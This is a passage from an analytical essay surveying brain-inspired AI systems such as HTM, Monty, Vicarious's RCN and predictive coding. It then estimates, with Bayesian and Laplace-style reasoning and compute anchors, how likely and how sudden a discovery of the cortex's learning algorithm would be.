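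*Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) uses the example sentence "boys eat many cakes". The first time the network processes it, the network has no prediction, so when "eat" arrives, every neuron in the stacks for "eat" fires. One neuron in each stack then forms connections to the neurons that were active for "boys". The next time "boys" arrives, these connections prime the chosen neurons, so when "eat" follows, they fire first and silence the rest of their stacks. The network now has a separate pattern for "eat" after "boys", written eat′. In the same way, eat′ comes to prime many′, which comes to prime "cakes".

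The extra patterns are useful when another sentence has the same middle. Suppose the network also learns "cows eat many weeds". The same stacks respond to "eat" and "many", but different neurons fire within them, so the network predicts cakes in one case and weeds in the other. A program that considered only the previous word would see "many" both times and could not tell the sentences apart. If an input switches on 40 stacks of 32 neurons, and one neuron fires in each, the number of ways to represent that input in different contexts is

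32^40 ≈ 10^60

*Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2015) describes a network of 65,536 neurons, arranged in 2,048 stacks of 32. Each neuron had 128 branches with up to 40 connections each, for a total of at most about 336 million connections. The network would run out of connections long before it ran out of possible patterns. The researchers fed it an artificial stream that mixed repeated sequences with random items, and it learned to predict the repeated parts. They then switched off neurons at random. When they switched off many, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the remaining neurons relearned the patterns.

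*Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2015) compares HTM with the LSTM (the network design that preceded the Transformer), two simpler kinds of neural network and a standard statistical forecasting method. It reports "comparable accuracy" on artificial and real-world data. HTM had the advantage of learning continuously from the data stream, without a separate training stage.

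Its lasting use has been in anomaly detection, which means noticing when a machine or a stream of measurements starts to behave oddly. HTM suits this job because it always has a prediction and needs no labelled examples of faults. The simplest score is the share of active stacks that it failed to predict:

anomaly = 1 − (active stacks it predicted ÷ all active stacks)

If 40 stacks are active and the network predicted 30 of them, the score is 0.25. Since some streams are always hard to predict, the software estimates how unusual that score is for that stream. *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025) still uses HTM this way and combines it with statistical tests.

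Anomaly detection is useful, but it falls far short of truly intelligent machines. HTM matched the LSTM in 2015, but from 2017 the Transformer replaced the LSTM for most language work. HTM was also hard to scale up. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory* gives a formula in which doubling the number of synapses quadruples the computation in one of the main steps, and it proposes special hardware as a remedy. Nobody has shown an HTM network that improves with size as Transformers do.

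### The Thousand Brains theory and Monty

Hawkins's next theory, the Thousand Brains theory, which he presented to general readers in a 2021 book, kept HTM's sequence prediction and added location. In this theory, each cortical column also learns where things are on an object. It keeps a map in coordinates fixed to the object, called a reference frame, and fills in the map as the eye or finger moves. A column can therefore learn models of whole objects although it senses only a small patch at a time. Many columns have their own model of the same coffee cup, and they settle on what they are sensing by voting.

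*On Intelligence* promised a new kind of machine, and this theory comes with a similar promise. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), which describes the design, says its principles will be "the foundation for a new type of AI". The open-source implementation is called Monty, after Mountcastle. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a timeline that starts in 2021, records the launch of a separate non-profit for the work.

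Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, published the first measurements of what Monty can do. They tested it on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty's counterpart of a column is a learning module, which receives a tiny patch of the scene through a moving sensor. At each stop the module stores a location in the object's own coordinates, the way the surface faces and curves there, and features such as colour. To recognise an object later, it keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and a score for the evidence so far. When the sensor moves by *v*, the module updates the location in every hypothesis:

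new location = old location + *R*⁻¹*v*

Here *R* is the rotation that the hypothesis assumes. The module then looks up what it stored near the new location. A match raises the score. A mismatch in shape lowers it, but a mismatch in colour does not, so shape counts for more. Monty answers when one hypothesis leads all others by a fixed margin or when no steps remain.

Voting uses almost the same formula. If two sensors are separated by *d*, one module can add *R*⁻¹*d* to its own location and send the result to the other as a prediction of its location. A module with its sensor on the rim of a mug therefore supports a neighbour's hypothesis only if it places the neighbour's sensor at the predicted location on the mug. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer steps to reach a decision and was about as accurate.

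| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen during learning | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is impressive because many of these objects have similar shapes and Monty had never encountered them in the wrong colour. A person would struggle with some of them too.

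The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, which apply the Transformer to images. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly and a vision transformer trained from scratch about 30%, where guessing would give 1.3%. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A vision transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs classified the objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at estimating their rotation. When the systems learned the 77 objects one after another, Monty kept nearly all it had learned, while the vision transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones.

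Monty needed about 34,000 times less computation than the vision transformer trained from scratch, and 528 million times less than the pre-trained one. The second figure is larger mostly because it includes pretraining, which took place before the transformer was shown any of the 77 objects. Pretraining took 90 passes through 14 million pictures, or 1.26 billion presentations, while training from scratch took 75 passes through 1,078 pictures, or 80,850 presentations. That is a ratio of about 15,600, which accounts for almost the entire difference between 34,000 and 528 million. Pretraining also gave the network features it can reuse on thousands of other kinds of object, whereas Monty starts afresh with each object.

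Even the smaller factor comes from comparing two different kinds of learning. Monty's programmers supplied the geometry of rotation and movement, and during training they told the system which object it was exploring and how it was turned, so learning consisted mostly of storing points on a map. The vision transformer had to work out from flat images (with depth added) how a turned mug relates to an upright one. Monty's training figure also leaves out the computation needed to recognise an object, which grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows. Leadholm and colleagues expect to reduce this computation by merging models and reusing parts.

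Monty's developers are careful about what they have shown. They say their main purpose is not to argue that Monty is superior to every other learning system, and they list what it can't yet do, including modelling moving objects, building complex objects out of simpler ones and choosing actions that change the world. *Major Milestone Alert*, the Thousand Brains Project's forum post announcing the results, makes the bolder claim that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" and is eight orders of magnitude more efficient, without mentioning that the pre-trained network matched it at naming objects.

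By early 2026 the team was working on compositional models, which represent an object as an arrangement of other objects, such as a logo on a mug. In a recorded meeting, *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), the Thousand Brains Project discussed which new abilities these models make possible, and whether to publish a paper on them or spend the time developing Monty. An outside paper, *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026), points out a more basic gap. Monty accumulates the same evidence whether its sensor passes over a smooth part, a curve and an edge in that order or in reverse. This does no harm when the object is a mug, but speech, music and actions depend on order. Hawkins himself made storing sequences central to his account of the brain in 2004.

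### Vicarious and the letter A

Dileep George left Numenta and in 2010 founded Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix. The company's first public result was on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. At the time, these usually showed distorted letters crowded together. Vicarious (2013) announced that its software solved CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others with up to 90% success, when 1% is enough to count a CAPTCHA as broken. In its headline, the company called this the first Turing test that an AI had passed. George said that solving CAPTCHAs "in a general way required us to understand how the brain does it". Phoenix said the software used tiny amounts of data and computing power and worked much more like a brain than deep neural networks did.

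The details appeared four years later, in *Science* in October 2017. The system, a Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), is a generative model, meaning that it describes how an image comes about. The software works backwards from a picture to its most likely explanation. RCN describes an object's outline separately from the surface that fills it. The outline is a hierarchy in which short edges make up corners and curves, which in turn make up a letter. Each part may shift slightly, but sideways connections make neighbouring parts shift together, so a stretched A stays connected. The surface is a sheet of patches whose colour and texture change gradually except where the outline interrupts them. Since the shape doesn't depend on the surface, a system that learned a letter from plain black type can recognise a striped or shaded version.

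RCN solves a problem that had protected CAPTCHAs. Software can easily recognise a letter once it has cut the letter out of the picture, but it has to recognise the letter to know where to cut. RCN does both at once by looking for the set of letters that best explains all the edges in the picture. If one letter partly covers another, RCN treats the missing edges of the letter behind as hidden, not as evidence that the letter isn't there.

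Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's, and that a model tuned to a single style solved up to 90%. Inside Science reports that people's accuracy on reCAPTCHA is 87.4%. These rates are for whole puzzles, so a 66.6% success rate on six-character strings would mean about 93% accuracy per character.

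RCN's savings in data were larger than its gains in accuracy. On a test of reading text in photographs, it beat the leading deep learning methods with a 300th of their training data. On CAPTCHAs, according to the *Science* paper, a convolutional neural network, then the standard deep learning design for images, needed a training set 50,000 times as large as RCN's. The network also failed when the researchers changed the letter spacing slightly, whereas RCN did not. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) notes that RCN learned from clean letters in representative fonts, whereas competing methods learned from large sets of distorted examples.

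The advantage in accuracy lasted about a year. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes an ordinary convolutional network trained on the 500 training images in Vicarious's reCAPTCHA dataset. It was 10% more accurate than RCN, even though it had to distinguish capital from lowercase letters and RCN did not. A deeper version, trained with altered copies of the images as well, was 20% more accurate than RCN and exceeded Vicarious's estimate of human accuracy. RCN could still learn a new style without distorted examples of it. But 500 examples are easy to collect, so anybody who only wanted to read CAPTCHAs no longer had a reason to prefer RCN.

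Later systems had even more data. For *Deep-CAPTCHA* (2020), Noury and Rezaei trained a convolutional network on 500,000 puzzles they had generated. They reported 98.3% accuracy on strings of letters and digits, though they tested it on puzzles of the same kind. Websites have since added puzzles that involve choosing icons or moving sliders. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) tested general-purpose models, which also write code and answer questions, on such puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 59.9%, while an open model from the Qwen3-VL family went from 39.3% to 84.2% after extra training on worked examples. These puzzles differ from Vicarious's, so the percentages aren't comparable.

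Vicarious attributed RCN's efficiency to what it called scaffolding. It argued that evolution gave the cortex structure that suits our world, and criticised the common preference for learning from a blank slate. This explanation fits poorly with the forecast that brain-like AGI will arrive suddenly, which depends on a procedure that can learn language and planning as well as vision. RCN's built-in assumptions, such as that objects have outlines and that nearer objects cover farther ones, help greatly with recognising letters but hardly at all with writing a business plan. If those assumptions make RCN efficient, then it is evidence that neuroscience can supply good ideas for vision, but not that anyone has found a general learning algorithm.

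Vicarious turned to robots for factories and warehouses. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* reports that the company had raised $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung. In 2022 it sold its business to Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Intrinsic announced that Phoenix and most of the engineers would join it, while George and a smaller group went to DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. Intrinsic wanted a robotics business and its staff. It has since become a unit of Google, tasked with bringing Google's AI research, including work by the Gemini and DeepMind teams, into manufacturing.

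### Kurzweil's pattern recognisers

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), subtitled "The Secret of Human Thought Revealed", the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a claim at least as broad as Hawkins's. He proposed that the cortex consists of about 300 million copies of one device, a pattern recogniser of about 100 neurons. Low-level recognisers respond to strokes, higher ones to letters, and still higher ones to words, ideas and eventually qualities such as irony. Signals also travel downwards, so once the recognisers for A, P, P and L have fired, the one for "apple" makes the recogniser for E easier to trigger. Even a smudged E is then enough.

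Kurzweil supported the theory largely with thought experiments, such as asking readers to notice that they can recite the alphabet more easily forwards than backwards. He had built successful speech-recognition software and suggested that its mathematics resembled what the cortex does. The software used hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence of unseen states, such as the sounds of a word, from a noisy recording. But the book didn't include a program that learned to recognise strokes, words and irony by a single procedure, and Kurzweil has not published one since. Deep networks replaced hidden Markov models in speech recognition over the following years.

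Without a program, the theory can't be scored against other systems. It is also loose enough to fit many of them, including the deep networks that succeeded, since they too combine simple features into complex ones. It therefore would not help an engineer choose between HTM and a convolutional network.

### Predictive coding against backpropagation

Predictive coding is a more modest case, and a better test in some ways, because researchers can train the same network with it and with the standard method and compare the results. If Millidge is right that the brain can't use backpropagation, predictive coding is a candidate for what it does instead. Each layer of the network tries to predict the activity of the next. In a common form, the error at layer *l* is

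*e_l* = *x_l* − *W_l* · *f*(*x_(l−1)*)

where *x_l* is the layer's activity, *W_l* holds the connections from the layer before and *f* is a simple function that each neuron applies. During training, the software fixes the first layer to the input and the last to the correct answer. It then adjusts the activity of the layers in between, over many small rounds, until the errors are as small as they can be. Only then does it change the connections:

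change in *W_l* ∝ *e_l* · *f*(*x_(l−1)*)

Each connection changes according to the activity at one end and the error at the other, and a synapse could have access to both. But the rounds of adjustment take time, and in a deep network the correction has to travel back from the output one layer at a time.

*Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) summarises earlier work in which predictive coding matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but did less well on ImageNet, which has far more pictures and classes. It also notes that the two methods produce interchangeable networks. The brain-like method can therefore complement the standard one, since someone can train a network with backpropagation and later adjust it with predictive coding.

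*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a doctoral thesis, calls scaling the main challenge for predictive coding. Researchers had struggled for years to train networks of more than about ten layers on large datasets. A mathematical analysis of simplified networks led to a version that trains more than 100 layers with little tuning, which the thesis describes as a first. The results are competitive on simple tasks. The added depth is real progress, but the thesis doesn't show that a network trained this way can match backpropagation on ImageNet, let alone on language, where models learn from trillions of tokens.

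### How the proponents explain it

The systems did well on small tasks their makers chose, but none has improved steadily with more data and computing power. Deep learning caught up with RCN on RCN's own dataset and surpassed HTM on sequences. Monty still leads on some of its own tests, and predictive coding has at best matched deep learning. George co-founded two of the four groups, Numenta and Vicarious, and helped create HTM before he built RCN, so the two groups are not fully separate attempts.

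The people behind these systems attribute the gap to the field putting its money elsewhere. In February 2026 George left DeepMind to lead AI research at Astera, a foundation that has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to AI and neuroscience. Astera's co-founder, Jed McCaleb, argues in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) that work inspired by the brain is "underexplored relative to its potential". He accepts that Transformers have produced remarkable results and will probably produce more, but thinks that investment in them may trap the field in a local minimum, where an approach looks best only because nobody has explored very different ones. He expects brain-inspired systems to plan over long periods, learn continuously and need only a few examples, which he says current systems can't do.

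In 2017 Vicarious objected that researchers isolate one ability, build a benchmark for it and then mistake a high score for progress towards common sense. It compared deep learning's superhuman results on photographs and games to ants' skill at tunnelling, which reveals little about general intelligence. It wanted a single model that could recognise, complete and imagine a scene without retraining. RCN did several of these jobs, while the convolutional network that beat it did only one, so this was a fair objection at the time. The objection is harder to maintain now that one LLM can describe a picture, write code and, after some extra training, solve most CAPTCHAs.

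The Monty team says that its work is at an early stage and did not start with language. Leadholm and colleagues think a system should learn as children do, first learning about objects by moving and touching, and attaching words to them later. They also argue that deep learning performs well only where its training data densely cover the possibilities, and that the physical world is too varied for that. On this view, poor performance on language is weak evidence about the method, because language is meant to come last.

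Each of these explanations can be true of a good idea or a bad one, and the complaint about funding is the easiest to check. Vicarious had $250 million and twelve years, and George then spent four years at a laboratory with vast computing resources. That is much less than the industry has spent on Transformers but far more than Byrnes's 0 to 30 person-years, although he starts counting only once somebody has an impressive system. Astera now offers George's group a decade of support and says the work will be done in the open. A useful early sign would be a single system that learns two unrelated skills, such as handling objects and following a conversation, without new built-in assumptions for each, and keeps improving with more computing power.

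## What the failures show and do not show

The record of HTM, RCN and the rest lends weight to the objection that somebody would have found a simple cortical algorithm by now if there were one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this argument proves. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone considers the failures, that a simple and findable algorithm exists. Let *d* be the chance that somebody would have found it by now if it does. Since nobody has, the revised probability is

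*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 50%. If *d* is 30%, the revised probability is 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or 41%, so the failures lower it only modestly. If *d* is 90%, the revised probability is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9%, so the failures count heavily against the idea. Two people can therefore agree on the record of failures and on how plausible the idea was initially, but reach very different conclusions because they disagree about *d*.

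The starting probability, *p*, matters too. Byrnes would put it well above 50%, because the brain itself is a working example of a general learner. With *p* at 95%, even a *d* of 90% leaves a 66% chance that the algorithm exists. But his critics mostly don't deny that brains learn, and instead argue from the length of the search, which bears on *d*.

A low *d* helps Byrnes less than it seems to, because an algorithm that people were unlikely to find in the past may also be hard to find in the future. Count the search from 1978, when Mountcastle published his case for a uniform cortex, and suppose that the yearly chance of finding an existing algorithm stays what it has been since then. With *p* at 50%, the chance of a discovery in the next 25 years comes out like this:

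| Chance of discovery by now, if it exists (*d*) | Chance it exists, given the failures | Chance of finding it in 25 years, if it exists | Chance of a discovery in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 17% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 38% | 11% |
| 90% | 9% | 70% | 6% |

The last column barely changes, so anyone who expects a discovery soon has to argue both that the past failures are excusable and that the search has become easier. If the yearly rate in the first row rose fivefold, the 7% would become about 25%.

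### What sets the chance of an earlier discovery

Few groups have tried to turn a theory of the cortex into a general learner, and two of the best known had a founder in common, so on that count *d* could be quite low. *Foom & Doom 1* mentions "decades of work and billions of dollars" spent on working out how the cortex learns, which would suggest a higher *d*, but much of neuroscience aims to explain brains. Mountcastle recorded from cats and Sur's team rewired ferrets, and neither was trying to build an AI.

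The count leaves out machine learning researchers who looked for better learning algorithms without caring about the brain. Byrnes's forecast allows for someone to reinvent the cortex's method independently, so these researchers were in effect searching for it too. Many thousands of them have tried to build working machines, with a great deal of money. If the algorithm is as simple as Byrnes thinks, it is somewhat surprising that none of them found it.

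Limited computing power is a better reason to discount the failures, because a researcher in 1990 could have tested even the right theory only on toy problems, where it might have looked unremarkable. But Byrnes himself thinks that training a human-level system would take about a thousandth of the computation that went into the LLMs of 2022. If so, many laboratories have had enough computing power for years, and its earlier scarcity is a reason to discount only the older failures. If the algorithm needs much more hardware than that, the failures are easier to discount, but a small team is less likely to be the one that succeeds.

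Nobody has measured any of these things. A *d* of 90% seems too high because few people tried to build the machine and most of them had weak computers, but 10% seems too low because many people in machine learning would have welcomed finding such an algorithm by accident.

### The precedent of neural networks

Neural networks are an example of an idea that disappointed people for decades and then worked. McCulloch and Pitts proposed them in 1943, and researchers were training them with backpropagation by the 1980s, yet Byrnes points out that deep learning was still a backwater in 2012. That year AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It learned from more than a million labelled photographs, on two gaming graphics cards. Earlier researchers had neither that much data nor that much cheap computing power. Someone who started from even odds in 2011 and set *d* at 90% for neural networks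 would have given them a 9% chance of ever working well.

The comparison with neural networks in 2011 fails because researchers already had the learning procedure then and lacked the means to run it at a useful size, whereas they still don't know the cortex's learning procedure. More data and chips would make one of the existing theories work only if that theory is roughly right. The cortical programs have also had fourteen years of the same hardware that transformed neural networks, and they haven't improved with scale in the same way.

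Choosing this example also introduces a bias, because people remember the decades of poor results only because the story ended well. To learn how often a long failure ends in success, one would need a list of ideas that had disappointed people for forty years, including those that still do. Alchemists spent far longer trying to turn lead into gold by chemistry, which is impossible. The brain's existence shows that researchers studying the cortex have something to find, but not that it is simple.

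### Counting the years

A cruder method uses only the duration of the failures, not the reasons for them. If something has not happened in *N* trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen on the next one as 1 ÷ (*N* + 2).

The rule's result depends on what counts as a trial. If the 48 years from 1978 to 2026 are one trial, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of success in the next 48 years. If each year is a trial, it gives about 49%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence by making the trials shorter and shorter. This leads to the formula that Alexander used for new AI paradigms, *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*), where *T* is the number of years without success and *t* the number of years ahead. With *T* = 48, the chance of success is 5 ÷ 53, or about 9%, within five years and 25 ÷ 73, or about 34%, within 25, and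 it reaches 50% in 2074.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the search began in 2004 with *On Intelligence*, the chances are 19% and 53%. If it began with McCulloch and Pitts in 1943, they are 6% and 23%. The later start gives higher chances only because it counts less past failure.

A more serious weakness is that the formula includes one imaginary success, without which it would give anything unprecedented a zero chance. This makes its early estimates far too high. A year into the search, it would have given a 50% chance of success within another year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs poorly when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait, as there surely was with the brain.

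Tom Davidson met this problem in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, on when AGI might arrive. He found "severe problems" with applying Laplace's rule and replaced it with a family of rules, in which the forecaster has to state how likely success was on the first trial. As Epoch AI explains the model, each calendar year is one trial with the same unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, if the first year had a 1-in-*m* chance, then after *N* failed years the chance of success within *t* more is

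*t* ÷ (*N* + *m* − 1 + *t*)

Laplace's rule is the case *m* = 2. Someone who thought in 1978 that the first year had a 1-in-100 chance would now get about a 3% chance within five years and 15% within 25.

Real data on mathematical conjectures give a similar answer. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* lists conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the date each was proposed and the date, if any, it was settled. The number still open fell as if half were settled every 117 years, or about 3% in five years and 14% in 25. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the data. One likely bias is that a conjecture proved within a month seldom becomes famous enough for an article.

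All these formulas rest on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, and the conjectures show how that can fail. In July 2026 a mathematician working with an LLM found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. According to the conjecture, if a certain quantity, the Jacobian determinant, is the same nonzero number everywhere for a polynomial transformation of space, the transformation never sends two points to the same place. In the counterexample, the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three starting points end up together (Fortune, 2026). On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems himself, said such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done" (Quanta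 Magazine, 2026).

It is unclear whether AI will speed up the search for a cortical algorithm in the same way. A mathematician can check a counterexample in minutes, but testing a theory of the cortex means writing a program and seeing whether it learns, and a nearly correct program may do nothing interesting. Still, a fivefold increase in the rate of discovery no longer sounds absurd.

The failures make a discovery less likely, especially in the next few years, but they don't justify dismissing the possibility. Byrnes's guess of "probably 5 to 25 years" implies better than even odds within 25 years. Counting the years of failure supports those odds only if the count starts in 2004 or later, so his guess rests on his view of the brain and of recent progress.

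### Late discoveries and sudden ones

Few people were looking for wheeled suitcases or a redesigned baseball bat, two of Byrnes's examples of late inventions, so *d* was low all along. Bitcoin is harder to classify, since some people did want digital money. Pearl's theory of cause and effect is a closer match, because researchers badly wanted an answer. The Jacobian conjecture may be the closest, since many able people worked on it and the answer turned out to be one explicit example.

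A forecast of sudden arrival also needs evidence about how fast progress is after a discovery, which these cases don't supply. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) addresses that question directly by looking for technologies that jumped ahead of their trend and measuring each jump in years. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

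They examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump that put a technology ten or more years ahead of the trend, and fifteen contained at least one of a century or more. Altogether they counted 88 jumps from 63 events. Many of these were in trends so irregular that the jump might be an accident of the data. Only ten events put a technology more than a century ahead of a clear trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that these clear, century-sized jumps occur at a rate of about 0.1% a year for each trend, or roughly 2.5% over 25 years. The jumps account for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends they checked had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so evenly that a point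 four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier image classifiers, although the contest had just two previous years of results to compare it with.

Some of the ten large jumps resemble Byrnes's forecast quite closely. Planes got faster every year from 1903, but none could set the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When Alcock and Brown made the flight in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Byrnes likewise expects brain-like AI to improve in obscurity until it does something that LLMs can't.

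High-temperature superconductors are a better analogy for a new idea in a field that people had searched for a long time. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which one worked rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and most physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at about that limit, in 1987 another that does so above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125. Extrapolating from the previous 75 years would not have predicted this jump.

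That case also suggests that a new kind of thing may affect the jump itself less than the pace of progress afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace says the pattern needs checking. If it holds, it favours Byrnes on one point, since a first surprise from brain-like AI would be a reason to expect more soon. But none of the ten events took a technology from useless to better than everything else at nearly everything.

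### Whether failure is evidence of a sudden arrival

If partial theories of the cortex gave partial results, programs based on them should have improved as neuroscience did. If nothing works until the last piece is in place, as in the steam-engine analogy, we would expect decades of toy results. The record therefore slightly favours a sudden arrival. To use invented figures, someone who starts at even odds, and thinks the record was 90% likely if arrival will be sudden and 60% likely if it will be gradual, would move only to a 60% chance of sudden arrival. The gradual view predicts much the same record as long as nobody has come near the right theory, and nobody may have.

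The cause of the failures matters more than their number. If researchers lacked a key idea, as nuclear engineers did before physicists discovered fission, a discovery could bring fast progress on existing hardware. If they lacked computing power, the history of neural networks is the better guide. There, the progress that mattered to the public was gradual, with ten years passing between AlexNet and ChatGPT while companies built larger machines. If too few people were trying to build anything, new money will bring more groups, and several are likely to reach the weaker versions at about the same time.

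Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the cortical theories of the 1990s and 2000s failed for lack of computing power, by running them with the same learning rules on a thousand times more computing power and data than their inventors had. If one suddenly became competent, that would repeat what happened with neural networks in 2012. If all of them still performed poorly, the missing piece would more likely be an idea. The date of its discovery would remain open, but brain-like AGI would be somewhat more likely to arrive suddenly afterward.

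## How much computing power it would take

Anyone who discovered the cortex's learning algorithm would still need computers to train it on. If training took one gaming graphics card, a student could do it at home. If it took a billion dollars' worth of chips, only a few companies and governments could try. Most estimates start from the lifetime anchor, the amount of computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood:

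10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

FLOP/s means arithmetic operations per second. Thirty years contain about 950 million seconds, or roughly 10^9. Ajeya Cotra used this figure in Bio Anchors, her 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, which tried to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A learner running ten times faster than a person would finish in three years instead of thirty, but it would perform the same total number of operations.

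### Where 10^15 comes from

Neurons don't do arithmetic, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith instead estimated how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task a person can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

Carlsmith relies most on a method that counts the signals arriving at synapses. When a neuron fires, an electrical spike travels along its fibre to its synapses and affects the neurons on the other side. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), puts the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15 and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. In a simple model, computing the effect of one arrival takes about 1 FLOP, and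 Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case real synapses are more complicated. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks the brain's slower chemical signals add little to this. He also thinks the computation for learning probably fits in the same range, though he is less sure of that.

Another method scales up from a task that computers already do. An image classifier Carlsmith examined uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, and the classifier would need 100 times more computation to match people fully. Multiplying by 100 and dividing by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up".

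The other two methods are looser. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict limit, because the brain may not work by ordinary FLOP. AI Impacts compared how fast brains and supercomputers move signals around and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not check that estimate.

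He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. Both estimates assume the right software and plenty of memory. He also warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low numbers. His main range puts the lifetime anchor between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, a 10,000-fold spread with the often-quoted 10^24 in the middle.

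### Why Cotra gave the anchor 5%

Cotra combined several anchors in her forecast and gave this one only 5% of the weight. She expected computers to be less efficient than brains, so she multiplied 10^24 by a factor centred on 1,000, which moved the middle of her estimate for this anchor to about 10^27.

One of her reasons was that neural networks need far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. To learn from that many examples with only the computation a brain does in a lifetime, she reasoned, a network would have to use very little computation for each second of experience, perhaps 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP. It could then learn from between 30,000 and 300,000 years of experience, but it would have to be at least 1,000 times more efficient than the brain, which she thought unlikely.

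Her other reason was that somebody would already have done it. DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. A lifetime's worth of computation would have cost about $10 million that year, and many companies could have afforded much more.

Byrnes answered both points a year later in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He argued that if the brain's algorithm is very different from deep learning, we can't estimate how much data it needs from how much deep learning needs, and that companies can't run an algorithm nobody knows. Developments since then fit both his reply and Cotra's doubt. Training GPT-4 took about 20 lifetimes' worth of computation and did not produce AGI, so one lifetime's worth, 10^24 FLOP, was not enough for the methods of the time. Nobody has tested whether it would be enough for the cortex's algorithm.

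Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because translating neurons into FLOP already includes it. A computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s at 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule draws 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 for the general inefficiency of machines would raise this to 200 megawatts.

Cotra based her penalty partly on comparisons between human technology and living things. A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of the comparisons behind one of her estimates, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Scott Alexander passed this on in *Open Thread 422* (2026) and asked whether everybody had missed it.

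### Byrnes's lower estimate

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI at human speed. This AGI would have to be able to invent new science as well as John von Neumann did.

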